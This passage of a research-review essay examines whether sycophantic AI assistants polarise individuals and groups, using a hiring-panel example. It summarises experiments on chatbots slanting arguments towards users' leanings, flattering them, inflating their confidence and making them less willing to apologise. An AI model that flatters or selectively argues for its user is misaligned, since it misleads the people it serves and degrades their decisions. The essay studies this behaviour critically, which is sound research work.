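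The headline figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and in those, anything that makes answers more random brings the two sides closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with people's certainty about which option was better, overall convergence fell to about 0.13. The effect is still clear, and it is in the opposite direction from what most people expected.

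Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Most of them (84.7%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. However, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices further apart, and only 10.0% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. Senior researchers and computer scientists were about as wrong as everyone else. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made divergence seem more likely.

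### What more sycophancy does

Sycophancy can still do harm. In the more sycophantic condition, the share of supporting considerations rose from 62% to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap between the two sides was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than in the control condition, which is indistinguishable from no change. So the extra sycophancy widened the gap by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to cancel the convergence that the advice would otherwise have produced, but not enough to leave people further apart than if they had never asked.

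The result also rules out the explanation that people see through flattery and react against it. If they did, the more sycophantic chatbot would have brought people closer together than the baseline one did. About a tenth of the surveyed researchers expected this reaction, and they made up nearly three quarters of those who predicted convergence.

With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.09, but GPT-5.2 did not narrow it. The newer model may only have followed the instruction more thoroughly, but the result is a reason not to assume that better models will be safer when someone asks them to flatter.

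Conlon and Schwardmann distinguished the chatbot's share of supporting arguments from its agreement with people and its flattery of them. The share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of people's final positions, and flattery was the worst. Rathje and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about political attitudes by a different method. For the panel, an assistant that calls a member's judgment of the candidate "really insightful" probably matters less than one that lists four reasons to hire her and omits the reasons not to.

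### Whether assistants are likely to get worse

If enough sycophancy cancels the benefit of advice, it matters how close commercial assistants are to that point. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included the models behind the leading chat products as of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But 73.5% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

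This comparison covers only a model's first reply to a short message with no history behind it. The researchers collected one set of replies from ChatGPT itself and the rest through the API, but Klem and Peters found three of their four models more sycophantic on the consumer website than through the API. Ordinary assistants may therefore be closer to the more sycophantic chatbot in practice than they appear here.

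Companies might still make their assistants more sycophantic if users wanted that. After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how useful and enjoyable it was, and whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these preferences could determine which chatbot they got. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points), and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The model mattered more, since people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

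In the political experiments, by contrast, people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots and chose them over disagreeable ones. Both findings can be true because Rathje and colleagues offered a choice between agreement and challenge, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Yu and Rau's finding that trust falls once flattery becomes obvious is consistent with this. People seem to want an agreeable assistant, and existing assistants are already agreeable. That is mildly reassuring about the future, though someone who has just argued with a colleague might want more sympathy than someone estimating a tax bill.

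People might also harm themselves by seeking advice on the wrong tasks. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people before each decision whether they would rather talk to an AI about that task or a later one. People were more keen to discuss the current task when it was complex or had a correct answer, and less keen when it was moral or involved predicting what someone else would do. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.20 both in the tasks people wanted to discuss with it and in those they didn't.

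The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among those who used it less, so heavy users weren't the most easily misled either. Perhaps people learn with experience how much to discount an assistant's agreement. But the experiment didn't assign how often people used AI, and those who choose to use it a lot may differ in other ways, such as paying more attention to its answers.

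### The *Financial Times* analysis

Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026) claims that the most widely used chatbots all nudge people away from the most extreme political positions. His data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. According to the news site Hvylya, he found that Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides moved towards the centre, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

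The analysis simulated changes of opinion and did not measure them in real people. In UnHerd (2026), the technologist James Rosen-Birch explains that the "users" were language models, half of them instructed to hold particular views taken from the survey. Burn-Murdoch had them discuss politics with each chatbot, then calculated each user's new position as 80% of its original position plus 20% of the chatbot's.

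With this formula, a simulated user at +5 who hears an answer of +2 ends at +4.4. If the chatbot agrees and answers +5, the user stays at +5. Because the scale ends there, simulated users at the extremes can only stay where they are or become more moderate, regardless of what real people would do. The 20% weight is also an assumption. Rosen-Birch points out that the study cited to support it tested chatbots whose task was to persuade people, and ordinary assistants don't have that task.

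Rosen-Birch also complains that the analysis ignores sycophancy, which seems unfair if Burn-Murdoch did check what happened when chatbots knew a user's politics. He measured how chatbots respond to people with strong views, and their answers were apparently more moderate than those views. This fits with the decision tasks, where 38% of considerations went against the user. But his measurement gives little evidence of how far anyone's views move after reading such an answer.

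The differences between products could affect how groups converge. If chatbots pull users towards the chatbots' own positions, a politically mixed group might converge on the centre-left when all its members use GPT, but might converge less when its conservatives use Grok and its liberals use GPT.

### Why the results differ

The two experimental papers agree better when the same comparisons stand side by side.

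| Comparison | Rathje and colleagues: political attitudes | Conlon and Schwardmann: choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot against no advice | No significant rise in extremity | Gap between the two sides shrinks by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Chatbot told to affirm against no advice | Extremity rises by 2.68 points | No significant change in the gap |
| Chatbot told to affirm against a less affirming one | About 5 points more extreme than after a chatbot told to disagree | Gap is 0.18 standard deviations wider than after the ordinary chatbot |

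In both papers, people end up more extreme after using a more sycophantic chatbot than after using a less sycophantic one, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't make them more extreme than no advice would. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing the middle row of one paper with the top row of the other. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal quarrels belong in the bottom row, because they compared a sycophantic chatbot with an unsycophantic one and had no group without AI. They are good evidence that sycophancy has an effect, but they can't show whether someone who consults an ordinary assistant ends up worse off than someone who consults none.

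The papers also measure slightly different things. Extremity usually means distance from the middle of the scale. A person who moves from +1 to −1 is just as extreme as before but two points closer to the opposing camp. An ordinary chatbot could therefore have brought people somewhat closer together on gun control without making them less extreme.

The top two rows still differ, and the subject matter probably explains some of the difference. Most people in the decision experiment had first seen the task a minute or two earlier, and a chatbot could easily tell them something useful about it. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times and may see their position as part of who they are. If people shift their positions mainly because of new arguments, an ordinary chatbot has less to offer them on gun control. Vinokur and Burnstein's opposing camps also converged less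 on popular topics. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may confirm people's choices more strongly in areas tied to their identity.

A hiring decision falls somewhere in between. It resembles the 30 tasks in that the panel members' opinions of the candidate are only a day old, and few members will feel that their identity depends on her. But in those tasks the chatbot could often supply relevant information the user lacked, such as how tax brackets work or how much share prices tend to vary. Here, its only information about the candidate comes from the member. It can suggest calling her references or point out that interviews are a poor guide to temperament, but it can't correct a one-sided account of what she said. I would therefore guess that there is less convergence here than in the experiment, though neither paper tested this.

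The movement is small in either case. If opinions on the panel's scale have a standard deviation of two points, an ordinary chatbot with the same effect as in the decision tasks would lower the like-minded panel's average from +2.0 to about +1.8. A chatbot instructed to affirm, with the same effect as in the political experiments, would raise the average from +2.0 to about +2.3 at most. Both changes are similar in size to the shift Brauer and colleagues measured after a discussion.

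### Do short, paid tasks understate the effect?

The decision experiment may have been too brief and artificial for sycophancy to cause harm. Participants talked to a chatbot about a shared fund for three minutes, which is very different from confiding in an assistant for months.

But a treatment that is too weak should have an effect close to zero, and this one had a clear effect in the opposite direction. Sycophancy also had an effect in short conversations. A chatbot instructed to agree made political attitudes more extreme, and the same kind of instruction removed most of the convergence in the decision tasks. Brevity could explain the result only if information worked quickly and flattery slowly. That is possible, but there was no sign of it in the ten tasks. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 in the first five tasks a person did and by 0.24 in the last five, a difference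 that could easily be chance.

Payment is a more awkward problem, because people who can earn a bonus for a good decision have a reason to listen to objections they might otherwise ignore. Participants could also earn a little extra for an engaged conversation, so they may have read the chatbot's replies more carefully than a tired panel member would. However, the ordinary chatbot also didn't make people significantly more extreme about gun control, where there was no correct answer to earn a bonus for. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that most of the researchers they surveyed had expected divergence in these tasks. Divergence therefore wasn't obviously unlikely, though the tasks may still not resemble ordinary life.

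The objection still applies to long-term use. The chatbots in the decision experiment started afresh each time, but a commercial assistant may remember earlier conversations, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that such context often makes a model more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. Those studies concern relationships rather than positions on a question, but they make it harder to assume that a single conversation shows all of an assistant's effects. To find out whether months of agreement make people more extreme, researchers would have to track their positions over that time and compare them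 with those of people who had no assistant.

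## What affirmation does to confidence and willingness to listen

An assistant that barely changes a panel member's position may still make her more confident in it. Her colleagues may then find her harder to persuade and give her opinion more weight. There is some evidence for each step, but estimates of how much an assistant's agreement raises confidence depend heavily on what researchers compare it with.

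### Evidence that only looks new

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that a sycophantic assistant can make even a perfectly rational person overconfident. They imagine someone who isn't attached to her own ideas, doesn't look for support for them, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. When evidence arrives, she multiplies her degree of belief in each hypothesis by how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales her beliefs so that they add up to 1.

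Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 60% chance that a candidate would be a good hire. He assumes that 80% of the points anyone could make about a good candidate are favourable, compared with 40% for a poor one. A favourable point then doubles the odds that she is good, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. He tells his assistant that he likes her, and it gives him four favourable points and one unfavourable, the mix he would expect for a good candidate. His odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 8 to 1, and his belief from 60% to 89%. But the assistant chose the points to fit what he had said and would have chosen the same mix for a poor candidate, so they gave him no evidence about whether she would be a good hire.

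A colleague might also start at 60% but tell his assistant about his doubts. If the assistant gives him two favourable points and three unfavourable ones, the mix he would expect for a poor candidate, he ends at 18%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that such movements cancel out across people. They assume that the probability of someone stating a hypothesis equals their confidence in it, so out of ten people who are 60% sure that the candidate is good, six say she is and four say she isn't. Across the ten, favourable points appear exactly as often as someone who is 60% sure would expect, so the average belief stays at 60%. With an unbiased assistant, whose points depend on what the candidate is really like, all ten would eventually reach the right answer. With a sycophantic one, the ten start in agreement but eventually split, with six nearly certain that she is good and four nearly certain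 that she isn't.

The argument depends on people not realising how the assistant picks its points. Someone who knew this would ignore the points and stay at 60%. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation of their results depends on the opposite assumption, that people expect the assistant to take their side and that they allow for this.

There is evidence for both assumptions. In a problem-solving experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most people didn't notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic than another. They rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and people who used AI more were no better at spotting the difference. But people in the decision tasks moved towards the other side after reading mostly supportive arguments, which is hard to explain if they took those arguments at face value.

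### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

To test their argument, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a number game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Players had to work out a hidden rule from examples that obeyed it, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something like "numbers that go up by 2". After each of three examples, players stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third examples, and its instructions differed between groups of players.

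| Examples from the chatbot | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the player's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the examples fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points when the examples contradicted it, so agreement made people surer of wrong answers. The difference in how often these two groups found the rule could be due to chance. Random examples clearly helped people find the rule, probably because a sequence like 14-2-88 rules out several wrong guesses at once. However, 16.1% of the players who got random examples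 never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess, so the 56.8-point drop in confidence is less certain than it looks.

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise players' thinking enthusiastically, but none about which examples to choose. Its players did no worse than those with the ordinary chatbot, with 11.8% finding the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the flattery, which fits what Rathje and colleagues found for political attitudes.

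Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one told to confirm people's guesses. It did in this game, but they suggest several possible reasons besides sycophancy. For instance, the model may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it, or continued the pattern it had been given. The experiment also had no comparison group playing without a chatbot. Such players might have become overconfident too, because people who choose their own examples in Wason's game mostly pick ones that fit their guess.

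The chatbot in the game also had access to the rule and could have shown players evidence that proved them wrong, whereas a panel member's assistant has only his account of the candidate. If he becomes more confident after the conversation, he is probably mistaking a new interpretation of the interview for new information about the candidate.

### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues studied confidence in personal conflicts, where there is no hidden rule to find. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 people in total imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma taken from Reddit, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches, over eight rounds of live chat.

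After the live chat, people whose chatbot had endorsed their behaviour felt more "in the right" than those whose chatbot had disapproved, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The imagined dilemmas produced larger differences, of 43% and 62% for feeling in the right and 21% and 28% for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had endorsed their behaviour.

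People also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. They rated its competence and integrity 6 to 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

Making the AI's replies warm and human-like rather than neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the AI's reply. These people trusted the reply more and thought it better than people who knew it came from an AI did, but it didn't influence them significantly more. A panel member who reminds herself that "it's only ChatGPT" may therefore be influenced just as much. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

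The comparison had no neutral reply, which people tended to read as mild approval anyway, so the differences between the two groups combine the effects of endorsement and disapproval. A panel member whose assistant agrees with her may end up much more confident than if it had disapproved, but only slightly more confident than if it had stayed neutral.

### Comparisons with a neutral assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, running its replies through the model a second time to remove affirming language. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes,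 but this result suggests that disapproval caused a good part of the difference they found.

The three-week experiment supports the same conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. The challenging chatbot questioned people's views and offered counterarguments. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly situations where they might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspective than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. Their certainty also didn't increase over the three weeks. Sycophancy had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person.

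Talking to the sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. At the end, they rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. They spent no less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as friends and family.

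A shorter experiment with 592 people is more relevant to what happens before a meeting. After one chatbot conversation about a personal problem, participants imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Compared with the neutral group, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected being understood to take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). If something similar happens with colleagues, a panel member might arrive thinking that she has already had the discussion. But people don't expect the same understanding from a hiring panel as from a close friend, so the effect may not carry over.

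People also don't readily choose the chatbot that would challenge them. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This group tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in discussions of policies such as a four-day working week. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The 200 participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the increase didn't differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 3.6% with the ordinary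 one and, oddly, 9.7% with the most sycophantic one. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

In their much larger experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann also measured how confident people were that their initial leaning was right. People who leaned in opposite directions moved further apart in confidence after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, but not after talking to the baseline one.

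So the evidence that ordinary assistants inflate confidence is weak outside the number game. Several of these experiments suggest instead that people become less sure when something challenges them. If so, an agreeable assistant does much of its harm by failing to raise doubts that people ought to have.

### Whether confident people stop listening

Confidence matters more to a group if it changes how members respond to disagreement. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, studied this with a simple task. People watched moving dots, judged whether they were drifting left or right, and said how confident they were. Then they saw more dots, always moving in the same direction as before, and could change their answer. In some trials, the researchers adjusted the dots to make people more confident without making them more accurate.

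Among 28 participants, those whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69). Recordings of brain activity from 25 people may explain why. After a confident choice, the brain kept registering evidence for the choice but largely stopped registering evidence against it. In a similar task described in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, people changed their minds after 12% of their more confident decisions and 20.5% of their less confident ones.

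Judging moving dots is very different from judging job candidates, and someone with good reasons for her confidence should be harder to persuade. It also isn't clear whether confidence gained from an assistant would have this effect. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, people formed beliefs about their own abilities from consistent feedback, then largely ignored feedback that contradicted those beliefs. By contrast, *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* reports that people who had become confident gradually, under the influence of others, were more flexible than those who had been highly confident from the start. More than three quarters of the people who started out highly confident didn't react when others challenged them.

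A panel member whose assistant made her more confident in the candidate might resemble either group. If she treats what the assistant told her as something she has learned, she may dismiss objections. If she thinks of it as someone else's opinion, a colleague's opinion could outweigh it.

People seem to gain confidence from AI much as they do from colleagues who agree with them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from panels of three or five AIs became more confident when the AIs were unanimous and less confident when the AIs disagreed. A member of a deliberating group who consults ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might therefore feel that she has three independent opinions, even if all three are agreeing with the same description she gave them.

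### Confidence and influence in a group

The chatbot experiments measured individuals who didn't go on to discuss the question in a group, and the studies of influence below didn't involve AI assistants, so the connection between them is an inference.

In *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017) analysed an online game in which people explored a place through street-level photographs and guessed where it was. Players first guessed alone and said how precise they thought their guess was, from "could be anywhere" to knowing the region. They then chatted with their teammates and agreed on a joint answer. The data covered nearly 12,600 team games, most with only two players. Fu and colleagues measured a player's influence by comparing how close the team's answer was to her guess with how close it was to her teammate's.

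More accurate players had more influence. Among equally accurate players, the more confident ones also tended to have more influence, though the correlation was modest (0.21). In 227 teams, the least accurate player was more confident than the most accurate one. Of these teams, 37% ended up further from the right place than their members' individual guesses had been on average, compared with 26% of other teams.

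Confident players introduced more ideas, but they didn't talk more, and their teammates weren't significantly more likely to take up any given idea. An assistant could increase a panel member's influence in the same way, by giving her more ideas to raise as well as more confidence in them.

Following confident people is often sensible. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), pairs of people tried to identify a suspect from the same line-up of nine faces. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and neither could see the other's. Pairs earned the most when both partners picked the right face. The better-informed partner was more confident and got their way in 61% of trials, compared with 32% for the other partner. With simple shapes instead of faces, the figures were 86% and 8%. Assertiveness and other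 personality traits made no significant difference.

This works because a person's confidence is some evidence of what they know. An assistant can preserve that connection by giving people better information, as the ordinary chatbot did on the decision tasks with correct answers. It can also help by expressing doubt. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. As a result, overconfident people judged their own accuracy better when the AI expressed less confidence than they did, and worse when it expressed more.

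A sycophantic assistant weakens the connection between confidence and accuracy by encouraging people whether or not they are right. Suppose two panel members are equally confident, but one has misjudged the candidate. Good advice would make the mistaken member less sure and the other surer, which would give the panel a reason to follow the one who is right. Sycophantic advice would make both surer, so the panel still couldn't tell from their confidence whom to believe.

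Barbara Mellers and Ike Silver, who studied when discussion makes groups more accurate, told Knowledge at Wharton that members' relative confidence mattered. Discussion was more likely to help when the members with the best initial estimates were also the most confident. They weren't looking at the general level of confidence. By this reasoning, if assistants raised every panel member's confidence equally, the same people would lead the discussion as before. It would be more worrying if only some members consulted an assistant, or if those who were wrong gained the most confidence.

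Discussion might not reveal the problem. Silver said that groups became more confident about 90% of the time, but their estimates improved only about 55 to 60% of the time. A panel could easily take its growing confidence as a sign that its members were right to begin with.

A panel of five may be less easily misled by one overconfident member than two managers deciding between themselves. In the experiment in *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, a confident member was more likely to get the group to adopt their answer, but confidence had less influence in larger groups, particularly when the confident person was wrong.

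## Which arguments reach the discussion

Besides making panel members more confident, assistants supply them with arguments. Like-minded people often know far more arguments for their own side than against it, so an assistant can favour its user's side and still give her a more balanced set of arguments than her colleagues would. Even if each assistant mostly lists points in favour of its user's view, the arguments that a like-minded panel brings to its meeting may not become more one-sided.

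### When a slanted assistant balances the pool

Suppose the members of a group know n arguments between them, and a share q of these support the side the group favours. Their assistants add m arguments that nobody in the group had thought of, and a share s of those support the same side. The supporting share of the enlarged pool is then

(nq + ms) / (n + m)

This is a weighted average of q and s, so the pool becomes more one-sided only if s is greater than q. The number of added arguments affects how far the share moves, but not the direction.

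Suppose a panel that leans towards hiring has 20 arguments, 15 for and 5 against, and its assistants add 12 more. The table uses the shares of supporting arguments that Conlon and Schwardmann measured for their two chatbots, and an invented share for a third chatbot more sycophantic than either.

| Assistants | Supporting share of what they add | Arguments for | Arguments against | Supporting share of the whole pool |
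|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 22.4 | 9.6 | 70% |
| Chatbot told to affirm | 77% | 24.2 | 7.8 | 76% |
| Invented example | 85% | 25.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The ordinary chatbot makes this panel's arguments a little more balanced, and the one told to affirm hardly changes the balance. These effects depend on the panel's starting balance. If the panel had started with 12 arguments for hiring and 8 against, the ordinary chatbot would raise the share for hiring from 60% to 61%, and the chatbot told to affirm would raise it to 66%. A mildly sycophantic assistant is therefore most likely to moderate a group that is already very one-sided.

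The calculation also assumes that people respond to the share of arguments on each side. They might respond instead to the surplus, the number of arguments for hiring minus the number against. With the ordinary chatbot, the surplus rises from 10 to about 13, which would push the panel further towards hiring. The results of the decision tasks fit the share assumption better, because people heard more arguments for their leaning than against it and still moved away from it. This isn't conclusive, because they would also have moved away from it if they had discounted the chatbot's support.

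The assistants' contributions will overlap, which makes a panel's combined list of points more balanced than any one conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimates imply that the ordinary chatbot raised any given supporting point in about 40% of conversations and any given opposing point in about 26%. If five members lean the same way and the points each one hears are independent of what the others hear, at least one of them will hear a given supporting point 92% of the time and a given opposing point 77% of the time. If there are equally many possible points on each side, 54% of the different points that reach the panel will be supporting ones, compared with about 61% in a single conversation. In practice, a model raises some points with nearly everyone, so the true figure is probably between 54% and 61%.

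In a mixed panel, the slants largely cancel out. If three members support hiring and two are sceptical, and each member's assistant gives 85% of its arguments to that member's side, 57% of the added arguments would favour hiring, compared with 52% with ordinary assistants.

### What members leave out

An argument can influence a group's discussion only if someone mentions it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed that group members mention only a sample of what they know. They expected this sample to favour facts that several members share and facts that support what the speaker already prefers.

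Shared facts are more likely to come up even if nobody is biased. If everyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member of a five-person panel will come up 30% of the time, and one known to all five, 83% of the time.

In their persuasive arguments theory, Burnstein and Vinokur assumed that arguments known to only one member mostly favour the group's side, so sharing them makes the group more extreme. Stasser and Titus studied groups in which those arguments favoured the other side. Groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each student. Together, the members of these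 groups still had all the facts, but only 18% of the groups chose A.

Discussion didn't correct the students' impressions. In the groups whose material favoured B, the share of students who preferred him rose from 61% to 75%. Students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most of them had already read these points on their own.

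In a hidden profile, group members can identify the best option only by pooling information that each of them holds separately. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when every member had all the information.

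Only one member of the hiring panel knows about the candidate's two abandoned projects, and no assistant can supply this fact unless he types it in. It also goes against the panel's leaning, and groups tend to miss facts of this kind. The assistants' general points, such as the value of fresh thinking, are more likely to come up because several members may have read them. Discussing these points also takes time that the panel could have spent on what its members know about the candidate.

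Getting everyone on the panel to share what they know seems to be necessary in a hidden profile, but often isn't enough. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the information that members held alone. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, found that people hardly ever solved a hidden profile even after reading a record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. They attribute this to people judging facts by how well those facts fit what they already prefer.

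Disagreement helps group discussions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. Each person first read part of the information, and the researchers then formed the groups based on which applicant each person preferred.

| Group before discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
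|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best applicant | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best applicant | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%, and one of them chose its applicant without exchanging any facts. Groups did better even when their members merely held different wrong opinions, although the assignment to groups was only partly random because the researchers couldn't control how many people would prefer the best applicant.

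Ordinary assistants may therefore have a drawback. If they bring panel members closer together before the meeting, as they did with opposing participants in the decision tasks, the panel may have less reason to go through the evidence. A sycophantic assistant might preserve a useful disagreement if members already prefer different candidates. No one seems to have tested either possibility.

Selective sharing also makes the discussion more one-sided than the pool. In the groups that agreed, people repeated facts that fitted their preference nearly twice as often as facts that didn't. Suppose the like-minded hiring panel is twice as likely to voice a supporting argument as an opposing one. Without assistants, 86% of the arguments it hears will favour hiring. Ordinary assistants still have a moderating effect, lowering the figure to 82%, while the invented 85% assistants raise it to 88%.

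That effect would disappear if members' preference for voicing supporting points over opposing ones were about 1.8 times as strong for the assistant's points as for those they thought of themselves. This is plausible, because someone who knows of an objection only because ChatGPT mentioned it may feel no duty to raise it, but may be glad to pass on a good argument for her own side. It would be well worth measuring how people choose which of an assistant's arguments to repeat to colleagues.

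### The same argument from four colleagues

If four panel members have similar impressions of the candidate and ask the same model about her, they may well get similar points. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, warn that AI could erode the diversity that makes a group valuable. They cite a 2024 paper by Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI made individuals more creative but made their work less varied as a whole. Advice on a hiring decision may overlap less than creative work does, since each member describes the interview differently.

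The danger is correlation neglect, the economists' term for treating sources as independent when they partly rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this mistake with an AI's advice and so takes the AI's agreement as independent support for what she already thought.

In a group, the error can be large. Suppose an undecided panel member hears an argument that justifies doubling the odds that the candidate is good. She should go from 50% to 67% sure. If four colleagues make the argument and she counts it as four separate pieces of evidence, she doubles the odds four times, to 16 to 1, and ends up 94% sure. She would be making the same mistake if all four had read the same newspaper column, but then one of them would probably mention it.

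*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if she neglects the overlap between its evidence and her own, because she counts the shared evidence twice. Distrust can compensate for this. In ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with an AI's help, people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. A panel member who gave each of the four repetitions a quarter of its proper weight would end up at 67%, which happens to be the right answer. However, people may discount an argument less when it comes from a colleague who doesn't mention ChatGPT.

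*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for repetition when they discuss options in a group. In Brauer and colleagues' experiment, the number of people who voiced a view seemed to matter more than how often they voiced it. Four colleagues with the same assistant would produce this kind of repetition, with several people voicing the same view.

Overlap also makes it more likely that everyone is wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 AI advisers, each of which is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about five times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between the variables that determine whether each adviser is right, this happens about 1.5% of the time. The correlation is assumed, not measured in real models. Five independent advisers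 with the same accuracy would all be wrong on 0.24% of questions, while five copies that always gave the same answer would all be wrong on 30%. Members who use the same assistant are somewhere in between.

Repetition can also help, because an assistant can spread a good objection. If three members read that they should call the candidate's references, at least one of them will probably suggest it. Without assistants, perhaps only one member would have thought of it, and she might have kept quiet. If all three suggest it, the panel would make a mistake only if it took this as a sign that three people had separately noticed something worrying about the candidate.

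### A bot that looks for missing arguments

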